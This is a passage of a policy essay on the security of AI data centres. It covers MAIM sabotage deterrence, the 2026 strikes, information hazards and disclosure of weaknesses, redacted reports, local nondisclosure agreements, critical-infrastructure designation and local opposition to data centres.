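The strikes in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia did not test MAIM, because the attackers were fighting wars that had begun for other reasons and none was trying to stop a bid for AI dominance. Clancy and Naugle treat the Iranian strikes as an early sign that data centres become strategic targets when AI adds to national power. They may be right, but their claim is much broader than MAIM's.

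The strikes are still relevant to some of its premises. They showed that fairly cheap drones can put a large data centre out of action for months. They provide much less evidence about whether sabotage could set back a leading AI project, because none of the targets belonged to one.

The evidence on escalation is mixed. Ukraine hit data centres in Russia, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. However, the two countries had been attacking each other's infrastructure for years, so a few more strikes changed little. Their war is therefore a poor guide to what would follow a Chinese missile strike on an American data centre in peacetime. Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centres also drew attacks on Russian ones within weeks, so the threat of retaliation protected neither side's sites.

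Yandex's reaction may be the most useful evidence for the theory. It moved its supercomputers and opened new zones at undisclosed locations. A company that expects attacks has good reason to hide and disperse its equipment, and in the simple model above, either step alone could end deterrence.

### Protecting data centres or keeping them vulnerable

Anyone who accepts MAIM has a reason to oppose some of the protection that security experts recommend. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) finds that a system of mutual sabotage threats would be stable only if each side could observe and sabotage the other's projects well enough. If only one country protected its data centres, it could threaten its rival without facing the same threat.

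Several RAND researchers favour protecting AI projects over threatening sabotage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient, drawing on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while hiding, dispersing and hardening their own so that an attack would achieve little. Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher alternative, in which the United States also threatens massive retaliation and keeps the state of its projects secret. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreements on red lines.

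This conflict is limited because many protective measures would hardly affect a powerful state's ability to attack. Spare pumps can keep a site running after an accident, and guards and better locks could block the cheap attack that worried the Harrises, but none of these would stop a missile or an air force. Burying a data centre, surrounding it with air defences or spreading its work over secret sites would change the military balance much more. Similarly, the 1972 treaty limited defences against ballistic missiles but let both sides guard their bases.

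Protection against theft is harder to reconcile with MAIM. The SL5 draft's isolated networks and strict vetting are meant to keep foreign intelligence services out, but they would also make it harder for those services to tell an ordinary project from a bid for dominance. Inspections could replace some of the lost intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest verifying chip locations and using AI to help inspect data centres, which might let a state show rivals how it uses its computers while protecting its model weights. Governments would have to agree on such inspections before their spies lost access.

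Hardening data centres could give a rival a reason to attack before the work was finished. Large underground sites and air defences would take years to build, and a rival watching the work might believe it was losing its last chance to stop a dangerous project. Mazarr proposes promises of restraint to reduce that fear, but he admits that the United States and China trust each other too little for promises to be enough on their own.

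## The dispute over discussing these weaknesses in public

Deterrence by sabotage works only if rivals can see each other's data centres, but most security advice is to show attackers as little as possible. A similar conflict exists within each country over how much the public should know. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) introduced the terms usually used to argue for secrecy. It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom also describes a common presumption in favour of knowledge and its spread, under which anyone who wants secrecy must justify it.

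*Types of information hazards*, a summary of Bostrom's categories, distinguishes data hazards, where specific data is dangerous, from idea hazards, where a general idea is dangerous even without details. An attention hazard arises when drawing attention to something already known raises the risk. A detailed plan of one site's cooling system could be a data hazard, and publicising an overlooked weakness described in an old manual could be an attention hazard. The fact that computers need cooling is neither, because everybody knows it.

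The case for keeping a weakness secret holds only if publishing the details makes an attack easier, likely attackers don't already have them, and everyone who has to act can learn of the weakness privately.

### Who would learn something new

Specific details help an attacker more than general ones. Someone who knows that large transformers take years to replace would still have to find out which site lacks a spare. Most of the evidence about chokepoints is this general, so the argument for secrecy applies mainly to plans, methods and the condition of particular sites.

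Capable states probably already have many of those details through their satellites, spies and engineers. Harris and Harris believe that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI labs, and that it may at times know more about OpenAI's advances than the US government does. If they are right, redacting a report may hide little from Beijing. But their claim is about companies' secrets, and a spy inside a lab doesn't necessarily know how its data centres get their power.

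An individual with a grudge has none of these resources, but may also lack the skill to use technical details. Secrecy is probably most useful against attackers in between, such as a terrorist group with some expertise but no intelligence service. It helps least against disgruntled employees, who know their own site.

Telling people privately works well for some of those who have to act and badly for others:

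| Who has to decide | What they need to know | Can they learn it privately? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The exact weakness | Yes |
| Government agency | The weakness and how many sites share it | Yes, if some agency is responsible |
| Insurer or large customer | Spare equipment and past failures | Usually, through a contract |
| Legislator | How common and costly the problem is | Partly, in closed briefings |
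| Resident | Water and power use, noise, fuel | No |

Residents, who can rely only on published information, need the least sensitive details. They can judge whether a site uses too much water without knowing how to attack it.

Private reporting to governments also has problems. It is mostly voluntary, and according to IAPS, OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had no link to a foreign government. A former researcher told the Harrises that labs try to crack down on technical staff they suspect of talking to the government. In April 2026, during a partial government shutdown, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had gone largely silent, according to an industry group's director quoted by Bloomberg Government, although the FBI was in regular contact with data centre companies.

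### Why a building takes longer to fix than software

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole system except the key. An army can change a key in minutes, but it can't quickly replace a cipher that thousands of soldiers have learned. Applied to a data centre, the principle means that guards and spare equipment should keep the site safe even if its plans become public. Publishing the plans of an existing, badly protected site could still cause harm.

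Software engineers handle that problem through coordinated disclosure. A researcher reports a flaw privately to the supplier and publishes it after a deadline, often 90 days. Without a deadline, the supplier could keep the flaw secret indefinitely and would have less reason to fix it. Coordinated disclosure doesn't protect everyone. CISA warned of attacks on AMI's management controllers three months after AMI released patches.

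A supplier can copy one patch to every customer. Each building needs its own repair, which may involve equipment with a lead time of years or require the operator to stop the computers. The Harrises think some shielding is impossible to add after construction. A simple calculation shows why the time to repair matters:

risk before the repair ≈ yearly chance of an attack × years until the repair

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a secret weakness carries a 1% chance of an attack each year, and the owner, under no pressure, takes five years to fix it. The total risk is about 5%. If publication triples the yearly chance but embarrasses the owner into fixing the weakness within a year, the total risk falls to 3%. But if the repair needs a part that takes three years to arrive either way, the risk is about 3% with secrecy and 9% with publication. Publication therefore seems most useful when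 the owner could fix the weakness quickly but hasn't.

The cheap additions one operator recommended to the Harrises sound quick to make. A deadline designed for buildings might well have expired within two years of the November 2024 site visit.

Operators already publish accounts of some failures after repairing them. Google's review of its Dutch cooling failure, available to customers once the cooling was working again, gave the cause, the duration and the planned changes. A government body can also discuss threats publicly without describing any particular site, as NIST did in its draft.

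### What redaction hides

The Harrises' report on a superintelligence project is the main example of a secret claim in this field. The full text reportedly circulated in the White House, and a redacted copy is on the website of Prince William County, Virginia, which has many data centres. The Harrises randomised the length of the redactions, so readers can't tell how long the missing passages were.

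Withholding the details may well keep a dangerous method from people who would use it. But county officials who took seriously the claim of a cheap, crippling attack would not learn from the public version what to require of a developer.

Some redactions cover names as well as methods. A former executive of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, told the Harrises that many legislators would want to "shut this all down" if they understood how badly spies may have compromised one AI lab. The Harrises explain that the executive wanted to move the riskiest research out of such companies, not to close them. They withheld the lab's name, which could have attracted attackers if published, but this also spares the company the reaction the executive expected. The Harrises could have named the lab to the dozens of congressional offices they spoke to, but voters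 and customers have no similar way to learn the name.

Insurers have an easier time because they can demand an inspection before selling a policy. If they couldn't, careful owners would pay for careless ones. Suppose half of all sites have a 1% yearly chance of a $100 million loss and the other half have a 5% chance. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge everyone at least $3 million a year, although a careful owner's expected loss is only $1 million. That owner has less reason to buy spare pumps. Inspections under a confidentiality agreement would solve most of this problem without making anything public.

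Independent engineers could test redacted claims in a similar way, by reading the full text and publishing only whether they found the cost and repair time plausible.

### Maps from satellites and public records

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how outsiders measure sites whose owners disclose little. Epoch AI's researchers check permits and count the cooling units outside the buildings. The number and size of these units indicate roughly how much heat the computers inside produce. When the researchers could compare a power estimate with another figure, the estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. They believe their database covers about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%.

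Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers Hub began with 13 American sites. Its stated purpose, in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), is to help the public, researchers, policymakers and investors understand the scale of construction. Epoch AI also sells research and advice, so it gains commercially from attention to the hub.

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, compares company announcements with images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee. It finds inconsistencies at both and concludes that announcements and permits are not enough by themselves. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's project, so this is not an independent endorsement. Satellite images also don't show the chips inside, but the study suggests using such images to help verify future AI agreements, which would help provide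 the transparency that MAIM's supporters want.

These maps rarely reveal a site that wasn't already public, because Google lists its own locations and several public directories list other companies' sites. But Slow Boring notes that Amazon won't give the exact addresses of its main cluster in Northern Virginia, for security reasons. Any similar secrecy in the Gulf did not stop Iranian drones from reaching Amazon's sites there.

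A better objection is that harmless facts can become sensitive in combination. Texas's Public Utility Commission has made this argument in court (Martinez and Goldenstein, 2026, *PUC sues Paxton's office over release of data center records*). The commission surveys data centres about their electricity demand, water sources and cooling. In October it sued the state attorney general's office to keep each site's county and water planning region secret, saying the details could help terrorists.

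The commission has a point about counties with only one data centre, where naming the county identifies the site and links it to the rest of its survey answers. Without the two items, however, residents could learn that a site in Texas uses a great deal of water but not whether the water comes from their own supply. Publishing totals for areas with several sites would protect individual sites, but it would not help residents of a county with a single large one.

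The attorney general's office has been sceptical of this kind of claim before. In a ruling on records about cryptocurrency mines, the office found that the commission had "failed to demonstrate" that the records identified technical details of particular vulnerabilities (The Texas Tribune, 2025). The commission sued over that ruling too.

The same combination argument applies to Epoch AI's annotated images, which save an attacker some searching, though they would save very little for a state with its own satellites.

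In wartime, governments have a stronger case for limiting images. On 6 March 2026 the satellite company Planet Labs began delaying new images of the Gulf states by 96 hours, according to *US Satellite Firm Blacks Out Iran War Images Per US Government Request*. It then extended the delay to 14 days, and in April it agreed to a US government request to indefinitely withhold images of Iran and the conflict region, Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters. Planet Labs planned exceptions for urgent needs and the public interest. Its competitor Vantor limited access under its own rules and said the government had not contacted it, according to New Space Economy's *Satellite Imagery Blackout* (2026).

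A short delay in releasing images protects ships and troops because they move, but it does little to hide a data centre, since a picture of a building stays accurate for months. Withholding new images does keep an attacker from using them to assess a strike's damage and decide whether to strike again, and it also keeps everyone else from seeing the damage. TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* reports that news organisations expected the restrictions to hamper their coverage. Amazon's customers, who waited until September to learn that some of their data was gone, had fewer ways to check what the company told them about its buildings.

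### Confidentiality agreements with local governments

Developers often ask local officials to sign a confidentiality agreement before discussing a data centre. AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Economic Development* reports that 25 of 31 Virginia localities with an existing, approved or proposed data centre had such an agreement. According to the Minnesota House, a resident in Pine Island, Minnesota, complained that the city and the developer had known about a project for more than two years, while residents had known for only four months before the city approved it.

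Developers give mostly commercial reasons for secrecy. Saxena (2026), in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*, quotes Stacie McDonald, whose firm helps developers communicate with residents. A developer comparing sites doesn't want nearby towns to know which properties it is considering, and may want to hide its tenants, financing and engineering plans. Tom's Hardware's *Many talks between data center developers and local governments* adds that developers worry about breaking insider-trading rules. Of these concerns, only protecting the engineering plans has much to do with security. McDonald also doubts the secrecy lasts long, because construction workers tell the whole town.

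Most of the commercial reasons for secrecy weaken once the developer has chosen a site, which is when residents most need to know. A nondisclosure agreement that expired before any public vote could still protect designs and financing. John (2026) argues in *Your Questions Answered*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, that secret deals force data centres on communities without their consent. Having the agreement expire before the vote would answer much of that complaint.

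Legislators have made little progress. By August, lawmakers in more than a dozen states had introduced bills to prohibit such agreements, but only Delaware's legislature had passed a transparency measure (Miller, 2026, *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*). Business groups opposed the bills. In September, North Dakota considered a ban on them for industrial projects in general. Governor Kelly Armstrong objected that the ban would let a state-owned bank promise confidentiality to a farm seeking a loan but not to an ethanol plant, News From The States reported. An amendment exempted information that state law already treats as confidential. This seems reasonable, but the Texas lawsuit shows how far an agency may try to stretch such an exemption.

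Public pressure has done more than legislation to curb these agreements. In 2026 Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI each said they would stop using them with local governments, though OpenAI kept narrow protections for business information. Saxena points out that the promises don't always cover partners and contractors. An OpenAI project in Wisconsin still has two agreements that its partners signed with a state agency.

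### Who gains from a warning

Critics of these warnings suspect threat inflation, making a danger look greater than the evidence justifies. This can happen without anyone lying. For example, the Harrises told Perrigo that even the most advanced data centres under construction were "likely" vulnerable, but the headline was "Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says".

Many of the people who issue warnings have something to gain. An executive at Salute, which sells security services to data centres, told Bloomberg Government about "an incredible uptick" in inquiries. Gladstone, the Harrises' firm, advises the government on the dangers it describes. American manufacturers benefit when the government bans foreign inverters. AI companies can use fear of China to argue for faster permits and public support, but they also have reason to play down their own weaknesses. Opponents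 of AI gain if people think data centres are dangerous to live near.

People who profit from a warning may still be right, but their warning is weak evidence if they would have given it whether or not it was true. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain weakness is serious. If a vendor would warn about it 90% of the time when it is serious and 80% of the time when it isn't, the vendor's warning should raise the listener's estimate only to 22%. If an engineer with nothing to sell would warn 90% of the time when it is serious but only 10% of the time when it isn't, the engineer's warning should raise the estimate from 20% to 69%.

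This reasoning applies only when the listener has to rely on the speaker's word. The Coalition for a Prosperous America campaigns for tariffs, but anyone can check its import figures, and some of them contradict its argument. Outsiders cannot check a redacted method or an unnamed source's account of a hidden radio, so the speaker's interests matter much more. Secrecy therefore makes the people who issue warnings less credible, even when they are right.

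### Whether AI is critical infrastructure

The US government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, communications and information technology. The American Security Project wants AI data centres to become the 17th. ARI proposes a broader sector that would also include AI models, chipmaking and the systems that deliver AI to users. Under a 2001 law, infrastructure is critical if its loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. CISA's proposed framework adds three conditions: the sector must provide common functions, existing rules must be inadequate to manage its risks, and it must benefit from the coordination that a designation brings.

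The case for better coordination is fairly strong. Data centres fall under several sectors overseen by different agencies, and the American Security Project says none of those agencies is responsible for leading the national response to an attack on a data centre. CISA had started to study how data centre failures could spread to sectors such as healthcare, but the 2026 shutdown halted that work.

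There is less evidence that losing AI would be debilitating. ARI cites a 2024 survey in which 64% of federal employees used AI applications daily or several times a week, but people who use a tool every day may still be able to manage without it for a week. The American Security Project counts more than 440 government uses of AI whose output is the main basis for important decisions. That is better evidence of dependence, though it doesn't show how long the agencies could manage without AI. In the 2026 strikes, people most missed ordinary cloud services such as payments and taxis. A cloud site that runs hospital records seems to meet the legal test more easily than a site that trains new models.

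A designation may also change less than its supporters hope. It doesn't by itself let an agency impose security rules, so ARI also asks Congress to authorise minimum standards. Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024, and in April 2026 it was still considering new cybersecurity requirements for them. A new American sector would overlap with the existing ones for energy, communications and information technology.

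Public access to information could also suffer. Since 2002, companies have been able to voluntarily give the US federal government information about infrastructure under a special programme that exempts it from public-records requests. The exemption encourages companies to admit weaknesses, but if officials came to regard every figure on a data centre's water and power as a security matter, residents would lose the information they most often ask for.

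The American Security Project proposes faster permits for energy projects alongside its security measures. It calls for at least $500 billion of extra investment in AI computing by 2030 and $2 billion for cyber and physical defences, so expansion would get at least 250 times as much as protection. Spare computing capacity does make a country more resilient, but the industry would want it even if there were no threat.

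### Local opposition and violence

Many communities oppose faster construction. Saxena reports that in November 2026 voters in four states elected candidates who had promised to pause, limit or attach conditions to data centre growth, and at least 14 Ohio municipalities passed bans or restrictions. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, ended developers' automatic right to build them in 2025. In October 2026 a Virginia senator proposed a three-year pause across the state, according to a headline in DCD's *US considering 35 data center-related developments on public land, land records say*.

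Pauses on data centres don't always last. Hill County, apparently the first Texas county to adopt a moratorium, replaced it with a checklist for developers after a lawsuit (Goldenstein, *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit*, 2026). In November, Texas regulators resumed reviewing data centre permits after a pause ordered by the governor (Scripps News, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, 2026).

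A federal designation would help developers argue that a county was obstructing national security and that Congress should overrule it, though the designation would not itself cancel a local pause. The possibility of a rival state encouraging local opposition could also make it easier to dismiss residents as that state's tools, even though their usual complaints about water, electricity, generator fuel and noise can be explained without foreign influence.

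A few opponents of data centres have turned to violence. According to CAIS's *AISN #71*, in spring 2026 someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had voted for a data centre, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". The American Security Project says protesters and anti-AI groups have also attacked equipment at data centres with homemade explosives, and that intelligence agencies have warned of worse attacks.

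Bloomberg Government describes the Indianapolis shooting as a sign of growing tension over data centres. The attacker needed to know the name of someone who had voted in public, but nothing about cooling or transformers. Neither Bloomberg Government nor CAIS blames published research or public argument. Angry rhetoric could encourage such attacks, but that would be a reason to moderate the rhetoric, not to hide technical facts.
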